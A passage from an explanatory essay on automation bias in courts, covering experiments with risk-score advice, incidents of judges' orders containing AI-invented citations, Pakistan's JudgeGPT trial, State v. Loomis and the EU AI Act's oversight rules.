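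Participants had all the evidence in front of them before they saw the AI's verdict, so the error here does not come from a failure to search. They seem instead to have discounted the evidence they had. Some of this discounting may have been reasonable, since nobody had told them how often the AI was wrong. Someone who assumes that the AI's verdict is based on information the witnesses lacked has a reason to become less certain when it differs from their own.

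Forming a judgment first did not protect people for long. After the judgment-first group saw the wrong verdict, their correct answers fell from 49 to 32. That was 43% correct, compared with 34% in the other group at the same step, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI also helped when it was right. In the first two cases, 63% of participants who saw its verdict before deciding judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged alone. A court that evaluated the system only on those cases would have had good reason to buy it.

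Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries. The AI's verdict was wrong in three of the nine cases. They removed the ambiguous witness statements and asked for judgments on a scale from 0 (low probability of guilt) to 100 (high probability). When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict gave an average of 18, and those who judged after seeing it gave 28. When the statements pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Wrong verdicts moved judgments by about ten points even in these easy cases. Correct verdicts no longer made a significant difference, probably in part because the cases left little room for improvement.

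Again, few people fully adopted the AI's answer. About 24% of those who saw its verdict before judging, and 21% of those who judged first, accepted at least one of its three wrong verdicts.

### Predicting crime with a computer's help

Agudo and colleagues asked about guilt, which risk scores don't estimate. Other experiments gave lay participants a task closer to a bail judge's. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, showed them a computer's prediction, and let them answer again. They told participants that the program was right 68% of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their prediction in 7% of cases.

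That number needs to be read as carefully as the agreement rates from court, because people have no reason to change an answer that matches the program's. If their answers had differed from the program's in 30% of cases, for example, changing 7% of all answers would mean switching to the program's answer in almost a quarter of those cases. People also had to answer before they saw the advice, so the study could test whether they discounted their own view, but not whether seeing a score first would have kept them from forming one.

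In experiments by Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw an algorithm's risk prediction made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone. Most participants would therefore have predicted more accurately by following the algorithm more often. But Agudo and colleagues report that participants also followed it selectively, doing so more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

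In another of Green and Chen's experiments, participants estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. As Agudo and colleagues describe it, people who made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, and then revised it, were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all. Agudo and colleagues found that judging first gave no lasting protection, but they looked separately at the cases in which the advice was wrong, while Green and Chen averaged over good and bad advice. The two findings could both hold if judging first improves overall accuracy without making people much better at resisting an error.

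### Finding the errors behind an agreement rate

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 lay people in the United States to grant or deny parole. The researchers based the profiles on real defendants' records from Florida, altered to balance race and sex. Participants made eight decisions alone and 16 with a recommendation labelled as coming from an AI. For another 32 decisions, they also saw a chart showing how biased the AI was.

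Daish and colleagues measured automation bias as the percentage of decisions that agreed with the AI, whether or not it was right. Agreement was 58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it, which is not a significant difference. The AI's advice had no significant effect on accuracy either. Participants were correct in 60.2% of decisions on their own and 59.4% with the advice.

The researchers had arranged the recommendations so that exactly half were right for each type of defendant. Someone who ignored the advice would therefore agree with it half the time on average, and 58.9% is further above 50% than chance would plausibly produce with this sample. The balanced design also makes it possible to separate good advice from bad. Let *a* be the share of correct decisions when the AI was right, and *b* the share when it was wrong. Accuracy is the average of the two:

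(*a* + *b*)/2 = 0.594.

Participants agreed with the AI when they were correct and it was right, or when they were incorrect and it was wrong, so

(*a* + 1 − *b*)/2 = 0.589.

Solving the two equations gives an accuracy of about 68% with good advice (*a*) and 51% with bad advice (*b*), compared with 60% with no advice. The bad advice added nine or ten errors per 100 decisions, and the good advice prevented about eight. These effects roughly cancelled out in the overall accuracy because the experiment contained equal amounts of good and bad advice.

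We can't infer from this calculation how large the effect would be for a judge. The participants were not professionals, no one's freedom depended on their answers, and some may have learned to ignore the AI because it was right only half the time. A court's risk score should also be right more often than that, so its good advice would outnumber the bad.

### Testing working professionals

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline whose system had miscalculated some of its risk scores. Agudo and colleagues cite the study as further evidence that people do not follow wrong advice excessively. The study is more relevant to judges than another online experiment would be, because the hotline's staff were making real decisions. Still, deciding whether to investigate a family is different from deciding whether to jail someone.

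None of the experiments described here tested sitting judges with planted errors, meaning wrong outputs that researchers insert on purpose. Doing so in live bail hearings would be indefensible, since some defendants would go to jail because of a false score. Judges could decide invented cases instead, but they might check more carefully if they knew researchers were watching.

Dane County's design suggests another way to test this, because court staff calculated the PSA for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. Auditors could recalculate the scores, find the ones that staff had got wrong by accident, as happened with Lamonte Mims in San Francisco, and compare the judge's decisions in those cases with and without the printout. But if 5% of the scores were wrong, a trial of 1,891 people would contain only about 95 such cases, or about 47 in each group. That would be enough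 to detect an effect as large as the 36 points in Manzey's first experiment, but not one of five or ten points.

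## Omission and commission errors with legal research and drafting tools

A research tool gives the judge text instead of a score, and text can be wrong in more ways than a number can. Some of these faults lead to commission errors and others to omission errors:

| What is wrong with the output | Error if the judge relies on it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| It cites a case that does not exist | Commission | Looking up the citation |
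| It quotes words that are not in a real case | Commission | Searching the case for the words |
| It misstates what a real case decided | Commission | Reading the case |
| It presents an overruled case as current law | Commission | Checking how later courts treated the case |
| It leaves out a controlling case | Omission | Researching the question again without the tool |
| Its summary leaves out a party's argument | Omission | Reading the party's brief |
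| Its summary leaves out a fact | Omission | Reading the record |

Relying on an overruled case is a commission error, because the tool covered the point and wrongly presented the old rule as current law. This is so even though the tool also left out the decision that overruled the case.

Commission errors are easier to establish with legal research and drafting tools than with risk scores. A bail judge may have no document that contradicts a false entry in a risk report, but an invented case is missing from every law database, so anyone can find the evidence against it by searching one.

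It can be harder to establish who made the error. The person who shows automation bias is the one who let the tool's output replace a search. If a clerk does this and the judge signs the result without knowing that AI produced it, the judge may have been careless, but she was deferring to the clerk.

### Errors that began with an intern or a clerk

On June 30, 2025, an opinion by Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, appeared on the docket, the court's official record of a case. Investors were suing the drug company CorMedix, which they accused of lying about one of its drugs. Neals (2025) later explained what had gone wrong in a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, in response to questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. By his account, the events were these:

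1. A law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone, although Neals and the law school both prohibited it.
2. The research went into an early draft of the opinion.
3. Staff normally put every draft through several reviews, which include cite-checking software whose results the clerks verify. This draft skipped them.
4. The draft went onto the docket by mistake.
5. On July 22, the defence lawyers sent a letter pointing out errors, and Neals withdrew the opinion.

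*Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* in Today's General Counsel reports that the opinion attributed an invented quotation to a real case, *Dang v. Amarin Corp.*, and cited a New York case that nobody could find. The lawyers' letter also alleged that Neals had misstated the outcomes and holdings of three cases, according to *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* in ABA Journal. Checking that each cited case existed would have exposed only the missing one, because finding the other errors required reading the decisions.

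The opinion stayed on the docket for about three weeks. During that time, Today's General Counsel reports, investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited it as authority. If the court in that case had relied on it, the court would have adopted the intern's error without using AI itself.

On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that blocked a new state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. According to MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted the statute, and referred to declarations by four people with no connection to the case. The state attorney general's office filed a motion to correct the order two days later, and Wingate replaced it on July 23.

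Wingate at first called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to explain them, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). In October, Wingate (2025) wrote to the same official that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile public information from the docket. The clerk's draft had then gone onto the docket without the usual reviews.

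Most of the false statements here were about the case itself, and the clerk could have checked them against documents already in the file. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and requires staff to print and attach each cited case. The printed cases would not reveal a declaration from someone uninvolved in the lawsuit, so the second clerk has to catch that error by comparing the draft with the record.

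Wingate said the root cause was a "lapse in human oversight", meaning staff posted a draft instead of a final order. That explains how the errors became public, but not how they got into the draft. The intern and the clerk had already made commission errors by passing on what the tools produced, and the reviews were meant to catch those errors.

Both letters come from judges with reputations to protect, so we should read them with some caution. They are dated a day apart and describe the skipped review in nearly the same words, which suggests that the judges worked from a shared text. Neither judge wrote whether he had read the draft before it went out, but either way the letters do not show him trusting an AI tool. If he had not read it, he relied on nothing in it, and if he had read and approved it, he relied on his staff to have checked it.

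Outsiders have little other evidence because both judges removed the flawed orders from public view. Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary chairman wants answers* reports that Wingate backdated the corrected order as if it were the original. Wingate's letter describes a docket entry recording that a new order had replaced the old one on July 23. A copy of the flawed order remains in the public file only because someone attached it to a later motion.

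### Invented cases in a lawyer's draft

In many American courts, the winning side's lawyer drafts the order for the judge to sign, which is another way AI output can enter a ruling. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes what seems to be an example from Georgia. A man obtained a divorce in 2022 after notifying his wife only by publication. She had moved to Texas, and in October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her.

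The husband's lawyer filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. The trial judge refused to reopen the divorce. The husband's lawyer had prepared the judge's order, according to its text, and it cited two of the seven cases. The wife pointed out the two invented cases on appeal. The lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief that cited 15 authorities. Seven were invented, and four were real cases with no bearing on the argument.

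The appeal court cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. It suspected that AI had invented the cases but made no finding about who had put them in the order. If the lawyer used an AI tool, she made the commission error with it, while the judge trusted a lawyer's draft, as judges did long before language models. Looking up two citations would have spared the wife an appeal, whoever had written them.

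### A judge's own reliance

A case from the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh comes closest to a commission error by a judge. In August 2025, a junior civil judge in Vijayawada ruled on objections in a land dispute after a commissioner had surveyed the property. The ruling cited four precedents, all of which an AI tool had invented, according to DW. The judge had used the tool directly, without a clerk or lawyer in between. ApniLaw's *Supreme Court Calls Trial Court’s Reliance on AI-Generated Fake Judgments Misconduct* reports that the judge admitted to the state's High Court that this was the first time they had used an AI tool to draft an order.

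The ruling may still have been right. Arora (2026), in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Citations Doesn't Vitiate Order If Correct Law Applied*, reports that the High Court let it stand in January 2026 because the judge had applied the correct law. But when India's Supreme Court took up the case on February 27, it called a decision based on invented citations misconduct, according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents*. A judge can make a commission error about an authority and still reach the result she would have reached anyway, so counting wrong outcomes would miss errors like this one.

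A second Indian case lasted much longer. In August 2024, the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai opened insolvency proceedings against a company that had guaranteed another firm's loans. Its order relied on six precedents. According to the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), three of the citations matched no case. The other three referred to real judgments, one of them misnamed, but those judgments did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted.

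A suspended director of the company appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved the debt elsewhere and that a later loan letter had dropped the guarantee. In September 2025, the appeal tribunal rejected her arguments and listed all six precedents in its own judgment. Her lawyer did not point out that the precedents were false until the case reached the Supreme Court. In July 2026, 22 months after the first order, the court set aside both decisions and sent the case back to the tribunal.

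The bank that had asked for the insolvency proceedings swore in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited the six precedents and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The bank has an interest in this version, but nobody seems to have contradicted it. If it is true, someone at the tribunal relied on an AI tool, though we do not know whether that was a tribunal member or an assistant. The appeal tribunal's members made a different mistake by trusting another court's citations.

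In a 2026 English case that the Supreme Court of India mentions for comparison, a junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's AI program had invented, and the supervising partners missed it. The High Court caught the error itself, without waiting for the other side to object. When the court asked about the passage, the firm replied with a misleading explanation that the software had also produced, which was the lawyers' second commission error in a row.

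### How often the tools are wrong

We cannot estimate from these incidents how common such errors are, because we know only about those that somebody noticed and made public. Tests of the tools give a starting point, although the best known are old. Watkins cites a test in which Stanford researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 200,000 legal questions. When the question was about a court's core ruling, the models hallucinated at least 75% of the time. All three were general chatbots not built for legal work, and their developers have since replaced them.

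The later range of 17 to 33% that Ho and Martin cite for legal research products was a large improvement, but even at the lower rate, the risk of error grows quickly when a judge asks several questions. Suppose an order depends on five answers, each with an independent 17% chance of containing a hallucination. The chance that none of them does is 0.83⁵, or 39%, so about six orders in ten would start from at least one false statement. Current products may do much better. At 2% per answer, about one order in ten would be affected.

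These rates count only false statements, not omissions. Researchers usually measure omissions with recall, the share of relevant authorities that a search finds. Suppose five cases control a question, and a tool returns four and describes them accurately. It has hallucinated nothing and its recall is 80%, but the missing case may decide the dispute. Calculating recall requires a complete list of the relevant cases, which takes experts a long time to compile, while counting false statements only requires checking what the tool produced.

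None of the tests described here measured recall. The best recent evidence of omissions is Ho and Martin's August 2026 comparison of open meetings laws in ten states, in which both AI tools left out relevant law. The sample is too small to give a rate, but it shows that omissions remain a problem in products lawyers and judges can use now.

JudgeGPT, the assistant for trial judges in Pakistan, can miss a controlling case when it searches for relevant law. Mehmood and colleagues gave it 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes, cut into passages of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The software ranks the passages by how well their keywords match the question and sends only the top ten to the language model, so the model may not receive a controlling passage that uses different words for the same idea. The collection also stops in 2024, so a search in 2025 could not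 have found a later decision that overruled an older one.

Lawyers and judges also missed relevant material before they had AI. *Judging AI*, a judge's account of trying generative AI on a case with a very large record, points out that keyword searches of the federal courts' filing system return too many documents and still miss relevant ones. To measure a research tool's omission effect, we would have to compare it with keyword search, because a tool that misses one controlling case in ten is still an improvement if the judge would otherwise have missed two.

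### Why omissions are harder to see

A judge can confirm in seconds that a case exists by typing its citation into a database. To find out whether an answer leaves out a case, she has to research the question again without the tool. That takes most of the time the tool saved her, and her own search may miss the case too. In the rule for when to check, looking for an omission therefore takes more effort (*c*) and has a lower chance of revealing the error (*d*). It is worthwhile less often, so she may sensibly check every citation and still never look for omissions.

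A judge also depends on the parties, who can only raise what they know about. In New Jersey, Mississippi and Georgia, one of the parties found the false citations or statements in a document it already had. To notice an omission, a lawyer has to know the missing case already or find it another way. If the lawyers on both sides and the judge's clerk all put the same question to the same research tool, they may all miss the same case. A person without a lawyer is even less likely to know that the case exists.

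Some omissions are easier to notice than others. When a summary leaves out a party's argument, that party can see that the order never answers it. The absence of a single fact from a long record is harder to notice, particularly if the lawyers mentioned it only in passing. A missing precedent that neither side cited is probably the hardest omission to notice.

Even when someone finds a missing case, they cannot easily tell why it was left out. The judge may have read it and thought it irrelevant, or her clerk may have overlooked it in an ordinary search. An invented case has few innocent explanations. This difference helped decide the Georgia appeal. The wife had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the two invented cases rebutted this presumption because they were a defect on the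 face of the order. An order that merely omits a precedent has no such defect.

Some judges worry more about what AI leaves out than about what it invents. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, describes a ruling as the result of dozens of small choices, such as which filing to read first, how to frame the issue and which authority is most relevant. When a judge asks an AI tool to analyse an issue, the tool makes many of these choices in seconds and presents only a polished answer. Dominguez Braswell considers this far more dangerous than hallucination.

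She offers no data for the comparison, and she acknowledges that a law clerk's memo hides the same kinds of choices. But a judge can ask a clerk why the memo leaves out a certain case. With a research tool, the judge would need a record of its searches, like the log that Ho and Martin reviewed.

All the court incidents described above are commission errors. We would expect this even if omissions were several times more common, because people almost never discover omissions. The known incidents therefore don't show which error judges make more often.

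### The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest study of judges using a language model is the trial of JudgeGPT by Mehmood and colleagues, with 1,559 judges from 118 district courts. That is about half of Pakistan's trial judges. All of them had volunteered for a course at the country's Federal Judicial Academy, and the researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

| Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
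|---|---|---|
| 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The first group was so large because the academy wanted more judges to have the tool and the training. The training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures with practical assignments, and the instructors repeatedly told judges to check the tool's output against the original sources.

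The training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Compared with the group that had no access, judges who took the JudgeGPT course logged in about 56 more times and submitted about 212 more prompts. For judges who had access but took only the general course, the figures were 10 and 25. Even in the group without access, 55% described themselves as frequent users of generative AI when the researchers surveyed the judges about three months after the courses.

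Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Going from no trained judges to the median district's share, about 20%, corresponds to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, a rise of 6.3%.

Mehmood and colleagues based this estimate on the judges who trained in March 2024, comparing the change in resolved cases between districts with more and fewer of them. They did not compare the three groups because Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, and the latest figures were for 2024, before the group without access had begun its course. They adjusted for lasting differences between districts and for national changes from year to year. When they reshuffled the assignments at random 1,000 times, few of the results were as large as the real one.

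Still, the effect looks too large for the tool alone to explain. If trained judges made up 20% of all judges and only they worked faster, each must have resolved about 32% more cases to raise the total by 6.3%. The average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month, so 32% more would be about 36 extra cases a month. But trained judges submitted only about five prompts a week, or around 22 a month, and it seems unlikely that each prompt led to more than one additional resolved case. Trained judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues or used other AI tools, or the districts with more trained judges may have been improving for other reasons.

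In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked the tool to explain the law, a procedure or a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing, editing or formatting the text. In the remaining fifth, they left more of the decision to the tool, for example by asking which ruling was right or requesting an order with little input of their own.

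Judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course used the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, on which language models are more likely to hallucinate. This probably reduced the risk of commission errors. But summaries can cause omission errors, because a judge who reads a summary instead of the file relies on the tool to include every fact that matters. The shift may therefore have replaced some errors that judges could have found by looking up the law with omissions that they could not have found that way.

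### What appeals and text quality can miss

Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs that the extra speed had made decisions worse and found none. In districts with median exposure, appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average rate. The decline was marginally significant and lost significance under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes. These results indicate that appeals did not rise sharply, but they are weak evidence about omission or commission errors.

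People appeal because they lost and think they can win, and an error in the order affects that choice only if they know about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that JudgeGPT led trained judges into a serious error in ten of every 1,000 decisions, and that the losing side noticed one of the ten and appealed. Appeals from trained judges would rise by 1 per 1,000. In a district where a fifth of the judges had trained and they decided a fifth of the cases, the overall rise would be 0.2 per 1,000. If clearer writing persuaded a few other losing parties to accept the result, the appeal rate could fall even though there were more errors.

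An appeal also does not mean that anyone has found the error. The Indian insolvency case would count as an appeal in any statistics, even though the appeal tribunal repeated the invented precedents. The appeals in the Pakistani data stay within the district courts, where a different judge hears them. Reversals by the High Courts would be more informative, but those courts may take years to decide.

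The researchers also examined about 4,000 opinions that judges submitted from before and after the courses. They used a GPT model to compare pairs of opinions by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall legal quality. The model rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of pairs from judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course, compared with 42% in the group without access. Two Pakistani lawyers assessed a sample of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with the model 70.6% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, so the model's assessments were about as good as another lawyer's.

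But someone who compares two opinions sees how well each is written and argued. An invented precedent can make an argument look stronger, and language models are good at producing text that reads well. Catching the invention would require looking up the citations, which was not part of the comparison. Omissions are even harder to notice from the opinion alone. If a witness's alibi is missing, the remaining facts may fit together better. The judges also chose which opinions to submit, and they may have picked ones they had checked carefully.

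JudgeGPT's answers have footnotes that link to the source passages, so the software could have recorded whether judges opened them, as Manzey's simulation did with its hidden readings. The platform data that Mehmood and colleagues describe cover logins and conversations, but not footnote clicks. They estimate that the courts saved about $38.50 for every dollar spent on the tool, based on the salaries of the additional judges the courts would otherwise have needed. The estimate leaves out the cost of unnoticed wrong decisions.

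## What the law asks of a judge who uses an AI recommendation

Courts that allow judges to use AI generally require the judge to make the decision herself, as the guidelines by Dixon and colleagues do. This requirement doesn't specify how thoroughly she must check an AI recommendation for the decision to count as her own.

A judge has clearly decided the 22-year-old's case if she compares all nine factors with his record, reads the police report and hears both lawyers, and she has not decided it if she signs the recommended conditions without reading anything. Many hearings fall in between. A judge might read the scores, ask whether the lawyers have anything to add, and adopt the recommendation after ninety seconds. She has probably decided the case in the legal sense, even if she didn't notice that the missed court date belongs to another man.

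The rules described below regulate what a judge may use a score for, what reasons she must give, or how companies design the software. None of them sets a minimum number of documents she must read or minutes she must spend on a case.

### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores, which were high for all three kinds of risk measured. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk scores. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

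Loomis argued that using COMPAS at sentencing violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three of his objections in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016):

| Loomis's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Northpointe keeps the formula secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate | He could check the 21 answers about his record in the report, and argue that other facts contradicted the score |
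| The score describes a group, so his sentence was not individual | A score can help a judge reach an individual sentence if she weighs it with other facts about the person |
| The score takes sex into account | This makes the predictions more accurate, and he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex |

Letting a defendant read the 21 answers solves only part of the problem, because he may find a false entry but cannot find a mistake in how the formula weighs them. The court also did not mention any wrong answer in Loomis's own report, so it did not have to decide what should happen when a judge relies on one.

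The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

These limits are hard to apply. The court also permits some uses of the score, such as keeping low-risk offenders out of prison and assessing whether supervision would work. But when the choice is between probation and prison, deciding that a man cannot safely be on probation amounts to deciding to imprison him. Loomis's judge cited the score as a reason to rule out probation. The court upheld the sentence because it concluded the score had not been determinative.

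The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to list the limits and give the judge five written warnings:

- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors, calling this a trade secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
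- The comparison group is national, and nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin.
- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

All five warnings concern the tool's accuracy or purpose. None includes an instruction to compare the score with the rest of the file. Whether such warnings change what judges do is a separate question.

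The court upheld Loomis's sentence even though his judge had not seen most of these warnings. One reason was that the judge said at a later hearing that COMPAS had only supported his own assessment and that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without it. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score.

A judge's own account is weak evidence of whether a score influenced the decision. A judge who sees a high score may read the criminal record in light of it and still sincerely believe that the record alone convinced him. Some of the students in Manzey's study similarly misreported a reading in a way that fitted the aid's wrong diagnosis. The rule requiring independent reasons does not solve the problem, because a judge can find those reasons after seeing the score. Loomis's report, for example, listed twelve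 earlier arrests that could have supplied them.

Two justices agreed with the result but wanted clearer rules. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may consider COMPAS along with other factors but may not rely on it, by which she meant depend on it. Her distinction is close to the definition of automation bias, since a judge who depends on the score has let it replace their own assessment, but a judge who relies on the score could write the same order as one who only considers it.

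Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. She added that the Supreme Court itself had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and the court had refused a brief from Northpointe. Her rule would give appeal courts more to examine, but a judge could paste the same paragraph about COMPAS into every decision. The explanation would also show only that the judge had thought about the tool, not that the judge had read the defendant's file.

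### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI software as well as the people who use it. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The high-risk category includes AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case.

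A legal research tool sold to courts would fit that description, but a general chatbot that a judge chooses to use may not, because the category depends on the maker's intended use.

Article 14 does not yet apply to these tools. The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group that includes court tools, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the new date in Article 113.

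Some tools may be exempt from the duties for longer or altogether. A model of a system that a company put on the market before the deadline gets a grace period as long as its design does not change significantly. A company can also conclude that its tool poses no significant risk of harm and therefore is not high-risk. It must document this assessment before selling the tool, and national authorities can ask to see it.

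Those national authorities will matter more for courts than for many other users. The amendment puts the EU's AI Office in sole charge of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except for systems used in the administration of justice.

The amendment has weakened a duty that already applied. Article 4 used to require organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding, which a court could probably do by offering a course.

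Even after December 2027, Article 14 will not determine whether a particular judge checked an AI recommendation enough. A well-designed tool makes oversight possible, but a judge can still accept its answer without opening any sources.

### Over-reliance by officials and by judges

English administrative law offers a more direct way to challenge a decision. Through judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, identify several existing grounds that could cover an official who relies too heavily on an automated system. Appeal courts in Wisconsin ask similar questions about a judge's sentence:

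| Ground for reviewing an official's decision | How over-reliance could breach it | Closest question about a sentence in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a relevant consideration | The official follows the system's prompt and overlooks other facts that should affect the decision | Did the judge consider the offence, the offender's character and the need to protect the public? |
| Using an irrelevant consideration, or making an error of fact | The official uses an output for a decision it was not designed to support | Did the judge rely on a clearly irrelevant or improper factor? |
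| Fettering discretion, or giving up the freedom to decide | The official does whatever the system prompts | Was the score the determinative factor? |
| Failing to inquire | The official does not learn enough of the relevant facts | Do the facts in the record support the decision? |

The Spanish judge reportedly treated a low risk rating as a reason to let a father see his daughters. If the rating covered only the danger to their mother, the judge may have made the second mistake.

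The legal objection can also depend on who made the software. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, distinguish officials who fetter their discretion by deferring to an in-house algorithm from those who improperly delegate it to an outside developer. They think uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches the principles against fettering and improper delegation. A judge who let COMPAS decide a sentence would in effect be delegating part of it to Northpointe, its developer.

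These arguments are largely untested. Kazim and Tomlinson write that courts had not yet applied the principles to automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues looked at policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in six countries, including the United States, Germany and India, and found that automation bias had not become a major due process concern in any of them.

The grounds apply only partly to judges. The duty to inquire probably fits them least well, because in American and English courts the lawyers supply most of the evidence. An official deciding a benefits claim may have to look for missing facts herself, while a judge can usually expect the parties to raise them.

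The judge's stated reasons are central when an appellate court reviews a sentence. In Wisconsin, a judge misuses her discretion if she imposes a sentence without explaining why. An order that said only "High COMPAS score, probation denied" would therefore fail review, but one with two pages of reasons might pass even if the judge had stopped reading the file once she saw the score.

Appeal courts also defer less to trial judges on questions of law than on matters of discretion. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin decides questions of law independently of the lower courts. If a research tool leads a trial judge to misstate a legal rule, the higher court can correct the rule without asking how she made the mistake. Sentencing is a matter of discretion, so the court defers to the trial judge unless she misused that discretion. Legal mistakes caused by research tools should therefore be easier to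 correct on appeal than poor judgments influenced by a risk score.

### What a challenger can prove

Kazim and Tomlinson point out that a court can sometimes overturn a decision without finding automation bias. If an official ignored an important fact, the person affected can complain about that, whatever the cause. Cases are harder when over-reliance is itself the complaint, for example when officials decide against everyone a system flags as high risk.

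Officials seldom admit to simply following a computer's recommendation, so evidence of it would have to come from patterns in many decisions. Governments may not have collected detailed enough data, or may not publish it. A high rate of agreement with the recommendations would not be enough evidence because, as the Dane County trial showed, people often agree with recommendations they have not seen.

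The difficulty of proof depends on what went wrong:

| Alleged mistake | Evidence available | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The order cites an invented case | The order itself and a search of a legal database | Whether the citation affected the result |
| The judge relied on a false entry in a risk report | The report and the document that contradicts it | Whether the entry influenced her |
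| The judge let the score decide | Her stated reasons | Whether she found those reasons before or after seeing the score |
| The judge never examined a fact in the file | Her failure to mention it | Whether she read it and thought it unimportant |

The other side can prove a false citation in minutes because it appears in the order, as happened with the withdrawn orders in New Jersey and Mississippi. A judge's failure to examine a fact is harder to prove, because the only sign is that the decision doesn't mention it, and judges do not mention everything they have read. Wisconsin appeal courts also strongly presume that a sentence is reasonable. A defendant there who claims that the judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not.

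Statistics about the aid would rarely fill this gap. In the earlier hypothetical, judges wrongly detained 20 people in the false-alarm cases without the aid and 35 with it. If the aid prevented none of the original 20 errors, it caused 15 of the 35, or 43%. A wrongly detained man with no other evidence could not show even that the aid more likely than not caused his detention.

The person harmed by an omission error sometimes cannot appeal. The former girlfriend whom the defendant threatened to kill is not a party to the criminal case, so she would usually have no right to appeal his release. She depends on the prosecutor to notice the threat and raise it. Judges therefore have a strong legal incentive to check citations but a much weaker one to look for what a score or summary leaves out.

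### Public confidence in human review

People seem to find a court fairer when a human has the final word. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The difference appeared to come mainly from beliefs about how accurate the outcome was and how thoroughly the judge had considered the case. Doubts about whether the person before the judge had a chance to speak mattered less.

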